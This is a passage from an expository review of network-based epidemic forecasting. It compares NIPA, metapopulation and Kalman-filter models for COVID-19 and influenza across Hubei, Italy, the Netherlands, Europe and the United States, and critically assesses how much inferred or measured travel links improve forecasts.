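The ambiguity in the two-city example arises in many other models. In *Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology* (2020), Prasse and Van Mieghem found that completely different networks can produce the same course of events in a broad class of processes that spread or interact on networks, including the SIR model. Pizzuti, Socievole and colleagues point out in *Network-based prediction of COVID-19 epidemic spreading in Italy* (2020) that no reconstruction method, including NIPA, can therefore reliably recover the true network from observations of the process, however accurate its forecasts are.

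Daily cases in most of Hubei's cities rose until about the beginning of February and then declined, so the curves had similar shapes. The counts therefore determine fairly well the total number of infections arriving from all cities, which is all a short-term forecast needs, but they probably don't determine how many came from each city.

NIPA's network is therefore a tool for calculating forecasts, and a government should not use it to decide which roads to close. The Ebola fits had the same weakness, since they could forecast cases for a week or two but did not show what share of infections happened at burials.

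### Eight methods compared

The Delft group and a colleague at Microsoft later ran a more informative test that included an isolated model, which fits each region separately. In *Comparing the accuracy of several network-based COVID-19 prediction algorithms*, Achterberg, Prasse and colleagues (2022) compared eight methods on the Hubei data and on data from the 12 provinces of the Netherlands in spring 2020. Four are versions of NIPA: the original, the isolated version, and two that use traffic data. Three are S-shaped curves. The last is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a machine-learning model for sequences that contains no epidemiology.

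They measured the error in cumulative cases by dividing the difference between the forecast and the actual count by the average of the two. The table gives the mean error over all regions and horizons of one to six days.

| Method | Links between regions | Error, Hubei | Error, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Inferred | 0.122 | 0.0381 |
| NIPA, each region separately | None | 0.129 | 0.0487 |
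| NIPA with fixed traffic data | Inferred, guided by traffic | 0.135 | 0.0384 |
| NIPA with daily traffic data | Proportional to traffic | 0.129 | 0.0429 |
| Gompertz curve | None | 0.141 | 0.0528 |
| Hill curve | None | 0.142 | 0.0531 |
| LSTM | None | 0.160 | 0.0570 |
| Logistic curve | None | 0.186 | 0.0735 |

NIPA had the lowest error in both Hubei and the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, all three versions with links did better than the isolated model. In Hubei, the version with fixed traffic data did worse than the isolated model, and the version with daily traffic data only equalled it. These Hubei results, from Achterberg and colleagues' own table, contradict their conclusion that network-based forecasting is superior to any other algorithm.

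Including the links lowered the error by 5% in Hubei and by 22% in the Netherlands. In Hubei, the error was 0.122 with the links and 0.129 without them, equivalent to forecasting about 1,130 and 1,138 cases when 1,000 occur. The equivalent forecasts for the Netherlands are 1,039 and 1,050. The isolated version achieved 89% of NIPA's improvement over the logistic curve in Hubei and 70% in the Netherlands, so most of that improvement did not come from the network.

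In the Netherlands, the links also helped mostly in the first weeks. After the beginning of April, NIPA and the isolated model had about the same errors. Achterberg and colleagues suggest that infections between provinces drove the epidemic at first and that the lockdown then confined it within each province. This is plausible and fits the findings for Ebola and influenza, where links mattered most for places the disease had just reached.

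It is less clear what the links represent in Hubei. The data begin only three days before the lockdown, so ordinary traffic can explain only the first infections. A link can also improve a forecast even if nobody travels between the two cities. For example, if testing expands in one city a few days before it does in another, the first city's counts will help predict the second's.

A gap of 5% could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers two regions during one wave, which Achterberg and colleagues acknowledge cannot represent COVID-19 in general, let alone other diseases. Forecasts made on successive days share most of their data, so if one is wrong, its neighbours usually are too. There are therefore far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

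The average also gives every region the same weight. The February preprint forecast totals of 93 cases in the city of Qianjiang and 19,826 in Wuhan for the same day. An error of ten cases in Qianjiang affects the average as much as an error of about 2,000 in Wuhan.

As with any forecast of a running total, the percentage errors would be larger for new cases alone. If 200 of a region's 1,000 cases are new, a forecast of 1,130 is 13% too high for the total but 65% too high for the new cases. The use of running totals also explains part of the difference between the two columns, since Dutch totals were growing slowly by late April and were easy to forecast.

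Achterberg and colleagues forecast no more than six days ahead because longer forecasts were too difficult. Around 1 February, before the epidemic in Hubei had peaked, no method was accurate even five or six days ahead. All the forecasts are single numbers, so nobody can check their coverage or calculate a weighted interval score. Achterberg and colleagues describe how to add intervals by running the model forward many times with errors drawn at random from its past errors, but they left this for later work. They also didn't include a forecast that repeats the latest number of new cases, which had been hard to beat for Ebola.

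The comparison is good evidence against the simple curves, which did worse than every version of NIPA in both places. The LSTM's result is weaker evidence about machine learning in general, because the model had only a few weeks of training data. Its forecasts were especially poor around 31 January, when the series was shortest.

### Why traffic data did not help

In 2020, Prasse and colleagues expected traffic data to make NIPA more accurate. For Hubei, the Chinese internet company Baidu published daily estimates of travel between cities. For the Netherlands, Achterberg and colleagues used official figures on where people live and work, adjusted with Google's data on how many people were still going to their workplaces.

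The version with fixed traffic data replaces the LASSO penalty with

ρᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ (βᵢⱼ − cᵢ · mᵢⱼ)²

Here mᵢⱼ is the number of people who travel from region j to region i, and cᵢ is a constant that converts travellers into infection probabilities. The penalty pulls each link towards the value estimated from traffic instead of towards zero. In the two-city example, if the traffic estimate for β₁₂ is 0.1, the method selects the second solution. The version with daily traffic data makes every link exactly proportional to that day's traffic. For each region, it then estimates only cᵢ, the removal rate and the infection probability within the region. The forecast assumes that traffic stays as it was on the last day.

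The results in Hubei were disappointing partly because the fixed traffic data came from 21 January, before the lockdown. The forecasts were too high around the start of February, until enough new counts had arrived to outweigh the outdated traffic data. Daily data avoid this problem, but the number of travellers may still be a poor guide to infections. The formula assumes that every traveller meets the same number of people and is equally likely to infect them, which is unlikely to be true of both commuters and families on holiday.

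A more basic reason may be that different networks can fit the same counts and give the same forecast. In the two-city example, both solutions give the same forecast as long as cases in the two cities grow together, so knowing which solution is right doesn't improve it. In the Netherlands, too, the original NIPA and the versions with traffic data had nearly identical errors after 1 April, when there were enough case counts to determine the forecast without traffic data.

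Traffic data can help under better conditions. Achterberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in ten regions that followed the SIR model exactly, with an R0 of 2, a known removal rate, and 100 initial cases, all in one region. In place of traffic data, they gave the method the true infection probabilities, each multiplied by a random number between 1 and 2. This version forecast the epidemic much better than the original NIPA. But the method can correct for the average overestimate, which leaves each probability within about a third of its true value, and real traffic data are probably much less accurate. The simulated regions also had very different curves at first, and the choice of network matters when the curves differ.

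### Adding lockdowns in Italy

NIPA's infection probabilities are constant, so its forecasts go wrong when a government imposes or lifts a lockdown. For the 21 regions of Italy, Pizzuti and colleagues multiplied all the probabilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the rules in force. They divided the period from 1 March to 9 June 2020 into seven phases. Nobody knew the right factors, so they tried seven sets. In the strictest set, the factor is 0.1 during the full lockdown from 10 March to 13 April, rises in steps to 0.8 in late May and returns to 1 on 3 June. In the mildest, it is 0.7 during the full lockdown and 0.99 in late May.

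The table shows how the factors changed the average percentage error in cumulative cases, compared with the original NIPA. Every forecast ends on 9 June.

| Length of forecast | Strictest factors | Mildest factors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 35% lower | 4% lower |
| 20 days | 34% higher | 5% lower |
| 30 days | 10% lower | 27% lower |
| 40 days | 18% lower | 54% lower |

These improvements may overstate what a forecaster could have achieved, because the best set of factors changes with the length of the forecast and a forecaster would have had to choose one in advance. For their detailed results, Pizzuti and colleagues made 30-day forecasts using the set that had reduced the error most over those same 30 days, by 32%. Even this set made the forecasts worse in seven regions, including Lombardy, which had the most cases.

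Another problem is that Pizzuti and colleagues applied the factors only to the forecast, not when fitting the model. The fitted infection probabilities therefore already reflected the lockdown, and a factor below 1 reduced transmission a second time, just as Italy was reopening.

The ten-day forecasts suggest why this still helped. They begin on 31 May, and all seven sets have a factor of 1 from 3 June, so they differ only in the factor for the first three days. A factor of 0.99 lowered the error by 4%, 0.95 by 19%, 0.9 by 35% and 0.8 by slightly more. The original NIPA was forecasting too many cases in much of Italy, and a lower factor probably helped by correcting this, whether or not it matched the actual rules. In the 20-day forecasts, the same kind of correction usually increased the error.

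The Italian study has no isolated model, so it adds no evidence about the value of the links. It does show how much forecasts several weeks ahead depend on policy assumptions. In the small region of Valle d'Aosta, the plain logistic curve was more accurate than either version of NIPA at 50 days.

### Removing reporting delays

All these methods use the published counts without correction, apart from some smoothing. *Reporting delays* (Ma, Van Mieghem and Kitsak, 2023) tests how much forecasts improve if the modeller first removes reporting delays from the counts. It fits an SIR model that divides removed people into the recovered and the dead to eight places separately, without a network.

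In this model, constant fractions of infectious people recover and die each day, so the number of infectious people, daily recoveries and daily deaths should all peak at the same time. In Spain's published data, daily deaths peaked on 1 April 2020, but the number of infectious people peaked on 23 April. Ma and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in reporting delays.

They assumed a general shape for the distribution of each delay and tried ten million random combinations of parameters. For each combination, they calculated the three curves without the delays. They kept the combination that made these curves most similar. With the delays removed, all three curves for Spain peaked around 5 April. The method can find only the differences between the delays, because shifting all three curves by the same number of days leaves them just as similar.

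Local discharge rules could explain some of the results. In Italy, the estimated reporting delay was 29 days longer for recoveries than for deaths, and hospitals there discharged patients only after a negative test. In Denmark, where discharge depended on symptoms, the difference was less than a day. But patients also take time to recover or die, and the method would treat any such lag as a reporting delay.

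For the forecasts, Ma and colleagues fitted the model once to the published data and once to the same data with the delays removed. They added the delays back to the second forecast before comparing it with the reported cases. Removing the delays cut the error by almost half in Denmark, the largest gain, but only slightly in Germany and hardly at all in Wuhan and in Hubei as a whole. Ma and colleagues assume that delays are constant, but delays in Hubei varied. For example, Wuhan's testing capacity rose from 200 to 2,000 people a day in late January.

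Ma and colleagues suggest that the similarity of the three curves after the correction could be an early sign of whether the correction will improve the forecast. Their figures give this little support, since Hubei and Denmark scored almost the same (0.71 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match).

The largest gain from removing delays is more than twice the 22% gain from using links in the Netherlands. The two figures come from different places and use different measures of error, so they do not prove that delays matter more than networks. But a modeller with limited time should probably start by removing the delays, since errors in the counts affect any model, even one with a perfect network.

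### Inferring how many contacts people have

A less ambitious use of case data is to estimate general features of a network, such as the average number of contacts per person, rather than every link. Guzmán, Malizia and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring contact network characteristics from epidemic data via compact mean-field models*, do this with a model in which people infect each other along the links of a random network. The model describes the network only by the distribution of contacts per person, without representing individuals. This distribution has two parameters, the mean and a measure of how much the number of contacts varies between people.

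The difficulty is again that different combinations fit the same curve. When the number of contacts follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the reproduction number is

R0 = μ × β / (β + γ)

where β is now the transmission rate per contact. With γ = 1, ten contacts and a β of 0.2 give an R0 of 1.67, and so do 18.3 contacts and a β of 0.1. In tests on simulated epidemics, the estimates of β and μ did fall along such a line, although they clustered around the true values. The results were worse when some simulated people had far more contacts than others and the fitted model assumed that they did not. It then overestimated β and underestimated the number of contacts.

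Guzmán and colleagues tested the method against contact data from about 500 COVID-19 patients in Seoul from January to April 2020. The records include when each patient's symptoms began, when they tested positive, and how many people they met in between. The average was 7.61 contacts. From the dates alone, the method inferred an average of 4.59 using the most probable combination of parameters, 8.96 using the median and 12.80 using the mean. Guzmán and colleagues prefer the first because it reproduces the epidemic curve best, and write that it closely matched the contact data, but it is 40% below the recorded average. The contact data are not fully reliable, since they depend on what patients remembered.

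Fixing the average at the measured value of 7.61 made the three ways of summarising the estimates give nearly the same result. A modest amount of measured contact data can therefore resolve an ambiguity that more case counts would not. However, the correct network again made little difference to the fit to the epidemic curve. The error in daily new cases was 0.41 with both the inferred average and the measured one.

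They made one forecast with the Seoul data, fitting the model to the first 26 days and forecasting the next ten. It was more accurate than the forecast from an ordinary SIR model, in which everyone mixes with everyone else, but one forecast is too little evidence for preferring one model to another. The method also works best with dates for individual cases, which few health departments publish during an outbreak.

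### Measured travel and undocumented infections

Measured travel can be more valuable for estimating how many infections the case counts miss. In *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2020) built a metapopulation model of 375 Chinese cities, with travel between them taken from mobile-phone data and separate compartments for documented and undocumented infections. They fitted the model to case counts with a form of the Kalman filter and estimated that 86% of infections (95% interval 82% to 90%) had gone undocumented before the travel restrictions of 23 January 2020. They also estimated that an undocumented infection was about half as contagious as a documented one.

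Li and colleagues took the links as known and inferred the unreported infections, whereas Prasse and colleagues, using NIPA, treated the reported cases as the infectious population and inferred the links. Infections found elsewhere can be used to estimate the number at the source, as with the tourists who caught influenza in Mexico in 2009. If one in a thousand infectious people in Wuhan travels to a certain city each day, and five of them arrive there daily, Wuhan must have about 5,000 infectious people, even if its hospitals have counted far fewer.

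The estimate can be no more accurate than the travel data, which Li and colleagues had to take from the 2018 Spring Festival season. An error in the amount of travel carries over to the estimated number of infections, as in the 2026 estimates of the Bundibugyo outbreak. A modeller cannot infer both the amount of travel and the number of uncounted infections from exported cases alone, and so has to measure one of them.

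## Influenza-like illness in Europe, 2014–2024: adding measured travel

Influenza returns to Europe every winter, and statistical offices count many of the people who travel between its countries. Modellers can therefore measure the links between countries in advance and test them on several epidemics, neither of which was possible in Hubei. *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* (Aalto, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) does this for 28 countries and ten seasons, from autumn 2014 to spring 2024. It forecasts weekly cases of influenza-like illness, roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat, one to four weeks ahead.

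They compared three versions of one model. The full network uses an estimate of travel between every pair of countries. The mean-field version uses only the European average. The isolated version fits each country separately. Such isolated models had been among the most accurate in Europe's forecasting hub in 2023–24, so adding travel between countries had to improve on forecasts that were already good.

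### Measuring travel between countries

Aalto and colleagues combined three kinds of travel:

- For flights and ferries, they used passenger numbers, mostly from 2023.
- For commuters, they used official figures on people who live in one country and work in another, and assumed that they cross the border on 60% of days. A commuter can carry an infection either way, so each one counts in both directions.
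- Nobody records most other journeys by land. As a substitute, they measured the length of each border and weighted it by the population density of the regions along it.

The border measure is crude. It does not account for mountains, so it may overstate travel between France and Spain, and it probably understates travel between Vienna and Bratislava, two capitals very close together. Aalto and colleagues multiplied it by one factor and the other two kinds of travel by another, and chose both factors to maximize forecast accuracy.

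In the model, the number of new infections per day in country i is

βᵢ · Sᵢ/Nᵢ · (Iᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ · Iⱼ/Nⱼ)

where Gᵢⱼ is the effective number of people who travel from country j to country i each day. Suppose 50,000 people a day arrive from countries where 0.1% of the population is infectious. Then 50 of the visitors are infectious. If the country has 10,000 infectious residents, the visitors increase new infections by 0.5%. If it has only 100, they increase them by 50%. Imported infections therefore matter mainly at the start of a wave. Aalto and colleagues estimate that travellers contribute less than 5% of the spread in almost every country. The exception is Luxembourg, where a large part of the workforce lives abroad.

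The mean-field version replaces the sum over countries with the infectious share of the whole 28-country population, multiplied by a constant. It needs case counts and population sizes but no travel data.

### A transmission rate that follows other countries

The links have a second role in the model. As in the Ebola fits, the transmission rate β changes at random from day to day, but here the model also pulls it towards a target:

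βᵢ(t+1) = βᵢ(t) + k₁ · [k₂ · β̄ᵢ(t) + (1 − k₂) · β₀ − βᵢ(t)] + random change

Here β̄ᵢ is the average transmission rate of the countries connected to country i, weighted by travel, and β₀ is a fixed value. The constant k₁ sets the strength of the pull, and k₂ sets how much of the target comes from other countries.

Suppose a country's β is 0.070, the average of its connected countries is 0.100, and β₀ is 0.075. With k₂ = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 0.100 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.095. With k₁ = 0.2, β moves a fifth of the way there in a day, to 0.075. The best forecasts used a k₂ of about 0.8, so the target depended mostly on other countries. The other numbers in this example are invented. In the isolated version, k₂ is zero, so β moves towards β₀ alone.

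Aalto and colleagues included the pull because cold weather or a new strain of virus changes transmission in many countries at once. The pull also helps in the autumn, because many countries stop reporting over the summer and their β would otherwise start at its value from the end of the previous wave.

### The Kalman filter

Aalto and colleagues estimated the state and β with a Kalman filter. Like a particle filter, it runs the model forward to the next count and then uses that count to correct the result. Instead of many simulated epidemics, it keeps one estimate of each quantity, its variance, and the covariance of each pair of quantities, which measures how their errors vary together.

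Suppose the model predicts 1,000 infections and the count implies 1,400. The new estimate is

prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

where K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the observation. If each has a standard deviation of 200, both variances are 40,000 and K is 40,000/80,000 = 0.5. The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.5 × 400 = 1,200, halfway between the two. Its standard deviation is 141, lower than that of either source alone. If the count were less reliable, with a standard deviation of 400, K would be 0.2 and the estimate would rise only to 1,080.

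Nobody observes β, but the filter can correct it through its covariance with infections. The covariance is positive because a higher β produces more infections, so an unexpectedly high count suggests that β was too low. If the covariance is 4, β rises by

4/80,000 × 400 = 0.02

In the network version, the filter does the same between countries. It tracks the number of susceptible people, the number of infectious people and β in each of the 28 countries, 84 quantities in all. If errors in its estimate of Slovakia's β tend to accompany errors in its estimate of Austria's infections, the filter also uses Austria's count to correct the estimate for Slovakia, even in a week when Slovakia reports no data.

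An ordinary Kalman filter requires a linear model, but new infections depend on the product of β and the number of infectious people, both of which are uncertain. The extended Kalman filter replaces this product with a linear approximation around the current estimates. Suppose the estimates are β = 0.30 and 1,000 infectious people, and nearly everyone is susceptible, so the model produces 300 new infections a day. If the true values are 0.33 and 1,100, the approximation gives 360 new infections, while the exact product is 363. If the true values are 0.60 and 2,000, it gives 900 instead of 1,200. The method therefore works well as long as frequent counts keep the estimates close to the truth.

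The extended filter also requires the slope of each model quantity with respect to every other. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (2026) derives a 9 × 9 table of these slopes for a COVID-19 model.

Ensemble Kalman filters avoid this work by running several hundred simulations and calculating the variances and covariances from them. When a count arrives, the filter shifts all the simulations so that their average matches the new estimate and their spread narrows, rather than discarding the poor ones. Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016) used 500 simulations in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, far fewer than the 100,000 particles in Steyn and colleagues' examples.

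The main danger is that the simulations become so similar that new counts hardly change them. In *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model*, Kramer, Pei and Shaman (2020) increased the variance between simulations by 5% every week to prevent this.

Aalto and colleagues had a similar problem in summer. When a country stops reporting, new cases in their model fall towards zero, and so does the filter's uncertainty about infections. In autumn, the filter attributes the first cases almost entirely to a higher β, which leads to poor forecasts. They therefore added a small, constant amount of uncertainty about new infections.

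They also had to estimate what share of infections each country detects, because this determines how high a wave can rise. If the model's susceptible share falls below 40% during a wave, which they considered unrealistic, the method raises the detected share and recalculates the last 12 weeks. Each summer, it lowers the detected share for countries where forecasts had been too high during the worst weeks of the past year. They set the infectious period to about 17 days, much longer than in influenza, because the filter is more stable when the model changes about as slowly as the weekly data. The fitted values of β are therefore useful for forecasting but are a poor guide to the biology of the virus.

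### How much the forecasts improved

Aalto and colleagues measured errors on a square-root scale so that large countries and winter peaks would not dominate the result. On this scale, forecasting 144 cases when 100 occur is as bad as forecasting 10,404 when 10,000 occur. They added up the errors for all countries and the four weeks of each forecast, and compared the total with that of the "same as last week" forecast.

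Over the ten years, the network model had about 23% less error than the "same as last week" forecast, and the isolated models had about 17% less. The network model therefore had about 7% less error than the isolated models (0.77/0.83 = 0.93). NIPA's inferred links had lowered the error by 5% in Hubei and 22% in the Netherlands, using a different error measure.

The ten years include the four seasons that Aalto and colleagues used to choose the models' constants. The gains were smaller in the six later seasons even when the constants came from all ten years, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The pandemic is a better one, because people travelled less and reporting was inconsistent, while the model's travel network stayed the same throughout.

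Around peaks, the network and mean-field models reduced the error by up to 25%, a large gain for a time when a forecast of "same as last week" is usually hard to beat. However, the test covered the ten weeks from five before Europe's peak to four after it, which included growth and decline.

All three models' forecasts were much worse at the onset of a wave than at its peak. The onset test ran from eight weeks before Europe's incidence crossed a threshold to one week after. The isolated models were only 3.6% better than a forecast of "same as last week", and only 1.0% better without the constant uncertainty about new infections. The full network model clearly did better than both the isolated and mean-field models. In 2017–18, for example, when the wave reached the Baltic states later than the rest of Europe, the network model forecast its onset in Latvia accurately, while the other two predicted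 too few cases or the wrong timing.

The links also helped when data were missing. Deleting 40% of the weekly counts at random raised the average error by 11.6% for the network model and 15.1% for the isolated models. Combined with the gains over "same as last week", these figures imply that the network model with 40% of the counts missing was nearly as accurate as the isolated models with all of them.

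Real gaps in reporting are harder to handle than random ones because, if many countries report late over Christmas, a modeller loses the neighbours' counts at the same time as the country's own. Aalto and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not reproduce actual reporting delays.

They also produced forecasts with intervals by simulating 1,000 possible courses of the epidemic. To set the width of the intervals, they tried several noise levels and chose the one that gave the best coverage of outcomes in the last two seasons. Good coverage in those seasons is therefore partly a result of this choice, and a new season would be a better test.

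### Where the improvement came from

The model uses the links both to import infections and to share transmission rates, and Aalto and colleagues tested the two separately. When they stopped β from following other countries, accuracy fell markedly. When they instead removed imported infections and let β follow only the European average, the model was about as accurate as the full network version. The forecasts were also much less sensitive to the amount of travel than to the constants that control how strongly β follows other countries.

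Most of the benefit therefore came from sharing transmission rates, which requires no travel data. The earlier example suggests why. Once a country has 10,000 infectious residents, leaving out its 50 infectious visitors lowers predicted new infections by 0.5%, while a β that is 10% too low lowers them by 10%, and this error compounds every day.

Some of the gain may be possible without other countries' data. Aalto and colleagues' isolated models pull β towards the same value in July and January, although influenza spreads more easily in winter. An isolated model with a seasonal target based on past years might achieve some of the same improvement. That target would not reflect an unusually early season or a more contagious strain, which other countries' counts can reveal in advance.

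Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does spatial information improve influenza forecasting?*, found something similar in the United States with simple statistical models. They forecast influenza-like illness in each state two weeks ahead, using data from that state's previous three weeks. They then added whether illness was rising or falling in neighbouring states, in the country as a whole, or in both. This improved the forecasts slightly in two of their three types of model, where the national average helped about as much as the neighbouring states did, but neither helped in the third type.

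The full network of measured travel was clearly better than the European average only at onsets. This advantage may arise because the travel data also determine which countries have the most influence on β, rather than because of infected travellers. Latvia's rate, for example, follows those of the countries it is most closely connected to.

The benefit also varied between countries. It was largest in those with strong cross-border ties, such as Austria and Slovakia, and generally smaller in populous ones. When Aalto and colleagues gave every country the same amount of travel relative to its population, the forecasts became slightly worse, so the differences in travel contained some useful information. The border measure contributed little. Forecast accuracy stayed about the same even though the measure's best-fitting weight changed considerably depending on which years they used.

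### Twelve countries and 35 American states

Six years earlier, Kramer and colleagues had tested a travel network in 12 European countries and found no significant benefit. Their study covered eight seasons, from 2010–11 to 2017–18, and used flights and commuting but no other land travel. For each strain of influenza, they forecast when an outbreak would begin, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. Models that treated each country separately were somewhat better at timing the peak, and the network was slightly better at forecasting the onset three to six weeks ahead, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two approaches were about equally good at forecasting the height of the peak.

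The evidence on predicting onsets early is especially limited because Kramer and colleagues scored only forecasts that predicted an outbreak, and few did so before one had begun. The network predicted an onset six weeks away only twice, compared with 11 times for the isolated models. It predicted an onset one week away 129 times, compared with 48 for the isolated models, which suggests that the network's links helped to predict imminent outbreaks.

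The two European studies conflict less than they seem to. In Kramer and colleagues' model, infections can spread between countries, but a change in one country's transmission rate does not affect another's. Aalto and colleagues found that linking whole countries this way adds little.

Kramer and colleagues' network version also used one infectious period and one set of limits on R0 for all 12 countries, so only humidity made R0 differ between them, while each isolated model could have its own values. Their comparison therefore tests the links and the shared values together. Too much sharing can worsen forecasts. When Thivierge and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients to all American states, their model was less accurate than repeating the last value. Aalto and colleagues' model is more flexible because it pulls the countries' values towards each other but allows them to differ where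 the data support it.

Kramer and colleagues mainly blame the influenza data. Some countries report influenza-like illness and others a broader category of respiratory infections, and most do not report the total number of patients who visited the participating clinics. An isolated model can still work with such data because it only has to fit one country's curve. In a network, the modeller also has to know how many people are infectious in Germany compared with Austria. If German clinics detect only half the share of cases that the model assumes, the model will simulate half as many infections spreading from Germany to Austria as it should.

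They also suggest that car and train journeys, which their model leaves out, may matter more than commuting, since only 0.9% of European commuting crosses a border. This is possible, but Aalto and colleagues tried to include such journeys with their border measure and gained little. Better data on road and rail traffic might still give a different result.

The same research group had more success in the United States. In *Forecasting the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* (2018), Pei, Kandula and colleagues used a metapopulation model to make retrospective forecasts for 35 states. It predicted outbreak onsets accurately up to six weeks ahead, and forecast onsets, peak dates and peak heights better than models that treated each state in isolation. The group also entered the system in the 2017–18 FluSight challenge, a CDC forecasting competition, according to *Evaluation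 of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*.

American data suit a network model better than European data do, because all states take part in one surveillance system, which also records total patient visits, and the census measures commuting. People also commute more freely between states than between countries with different languages and labour laws. *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* found that influenza spreads mostly over short distances there. The risk of transmission from an infected place is roughly inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.2, so doubling the distance reduces the risk by almost 80%.

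This is compatible with Thivierge and colleagues' finding that neighbouring states are no more informative than the national average. They forecast the level of illness throughout the season, and for most of that time a state already has its own outbreak. Neighbours matter more for predicting when the outbreak will start.

### Boroughs and neighbourhoods of New York

If local travel matters most, a network might help even more within a city. Yang and colleagues tested this with emergency-department visits in New York from 2008 to 2013. The data covered two waves of the 2009 pandemic and five ordinary influenza seasons, two of them only partly. They ran one model for the city's five boroughs and another for its 42 neighbourhoods, and estimated commuting from population density and distance.

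A forecast of an onset counted as correct if it was within one week of the actual date. Forecasts of an outbreak's length and total size also had to get the onset right. The table shows how much the links changed the share of correct forecasts, in percentage points.

| | Onset | Length | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boroughs, ordinary seasons | +2.4 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| Boroughs, pandemic waves | +0.9 | +8.3 | +14 |
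| Neighbourhoods, ordinary seasons | +7.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| Neighbourhoods, pandemic waves | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

In ordinary seasons, the links improved forecasts of when influenza would arrive but worsened forecasts of its later course. Yang and colleagues conclude that local transmission drives an outbreak once it is established. During the pandemic, the virus spread through the city quickly and the boroughs' curves rose and fell together, so each borough's counts probably helped to estimate the others'.

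Links between neighbourhoods worsened most forecasts, except those of onset in ordinary seasons. A neighbourhood of about 200,000 people has few influenza visits in a week, so chance and differences in how readily people go to hospital strongly affect its counts. The filter uses an unusually high count in one neighbourhood to adjust its estimates for the others, so it can spread the error. When Yang and colleagues smoothed the counts over three or five weeks, the network model did almost as well as the isolated models. But the smoothing also used counts from later weeks, so a forecaster could not have applied it to the latest counts.

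Yang and colleagues found nearly all these differences statistically significant, but their tests treat thousands of overlapping forecasts as independent evidence. The forecasts come from only seven outbreaks, and those in the pandemic rows come from two.

More accurate travel data made little difference to the forecasts. When Yang and colleagues replaced their estimates of commuting between boroughs with census figures, accuracy stayed about the same. *Forecasting influenza activity using machine-learned mobility map* (Venkatramanan, Sadilek and colleagues, 2021) compared several travel networks for the same boroughs, including one built from the location records of hundreds of millions of smartphones. Over the 2016–17 season, forecasts one to four weeks ahead were about as accurate with the smartphone network as with a commuter survey or a standard formula based on population and distance.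 All three did better than a model without travel. A simpler gravity formula, not fitted to any travel data, did worse.

Venkatramanan and colleagues also found that the model without travel was the most accurate in the early weeks, especially before the onset. Yang and colleagues found the opposite in the same boroughs, but they scored forecasts of the onset date, while Venkatramanan and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly visits. The ranking of the networks also changed from season to season. It is therefore uncertain whether a network helps before a wave begins in a city whose boroughs are so closely connected.

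Venkatramanan and colleagues also left one borough's counts out of the fit and reconstructed its epidemic from the other four. This worked well, as Aalto and colleagues' test with missing data would suggest. But the boroughs' influenza curves usually have nearly the same shape (their average correlation was 0.955 in Yang and colleagues' data), so averaging the other four curves would probably have given a good estimate too.

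### Dutch municipalities during COVID-19

Imported infections should matter more in a small town, where a large share of workers may commute, than in a whole country. In *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022) studied the 355 municipalities of the Netherlands from July to December 2020. They made 14-day forecasts with an SEIR model that has one transmission rate for contacts within a municipality and another for contacts through travel. They estimated travel from the same kinds of commuting data that Achterberg and colleagues had used for the Dutch provinces.

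Both transmission rates apply to the whole country, so without travel the model still gives every municipality the same local transmission rate. Comparing the model with and without travel therefore isolates the effect of imported infections. Including them reduced the average error in 319 municipalities, or 90%. The improvement was larger in municipalities with more incoming commuters per resident (a correlation of 0.56), but it did not depend on the absolute number of commuters.

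The benefit of including travel disappeared when people stopped commuting. From 14 October, when the government strongly advised people to work from home, including travel no longer clearly improved the model's fit. After further restrictions on 4 November, the forecasts with and without travel were equally accurate. Achterberg and colleagues had found the same pattern in the provinces during the spring lockdown.

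Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues forecast the distribution of cases across municipalities better than the number of cases. From mid-September to mid-November, their forecast ranking of municipalities by share of national cases was at times strongly correlated with the actual ranking, and including travel improved the correlation. A ministry could use such a ranking to decide where to send testing teams. The result would be more impressive if the forecast were also more accurate than the previous two weeks' ranking, but they do not report that comparison.

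Forecasts of total cases were often wrong in the week after restrictions changed. A national restriction reduces transmission in most places at once, so it changes the total much more than each place's share. The model could not include such a change in time because it calculates the number of people who are infected but not yet infectious from the cases reported over the following seven days. Each forecast must therefore start a week in the past, with transmission rates from the week before that.

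A forecast made on 21 October, for example, used average transmission rates from 7 to 13 October. Bars and restaurants closed on 14 October, so the forecast used no data from after the closure, and it had large errors in many parts of the country. The forecast of 11 November also came a week after new restrictions, but it was much better because transmission rates were more stable at that time. Commuting data could not have corrected the October forecast, since most of the change was in how often people infected others in their own town.

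## Influenza at Harvard, 2009: watching the friends of randomly chosen people

A health department can also use a network to decide whom to observe. If some people tend to catch an infection before everyone else, cases among them give early warning of an outbreak. In autumn 2009, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler tested this idea on students at Harvard College, using a method of finding such people without mapping the whole network.

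### The friendship paradox

The method relies on the friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have more friends than they do, on average. Suppose one person is friends with four others, who are not friends with each other. The five people have an average of (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6 friends. Each of the other four has a single friend, who has 4 friends, and the first person's friends have 1 friend each. Averaged over all five people, their friends have (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1)/5 = 3.4 friends.

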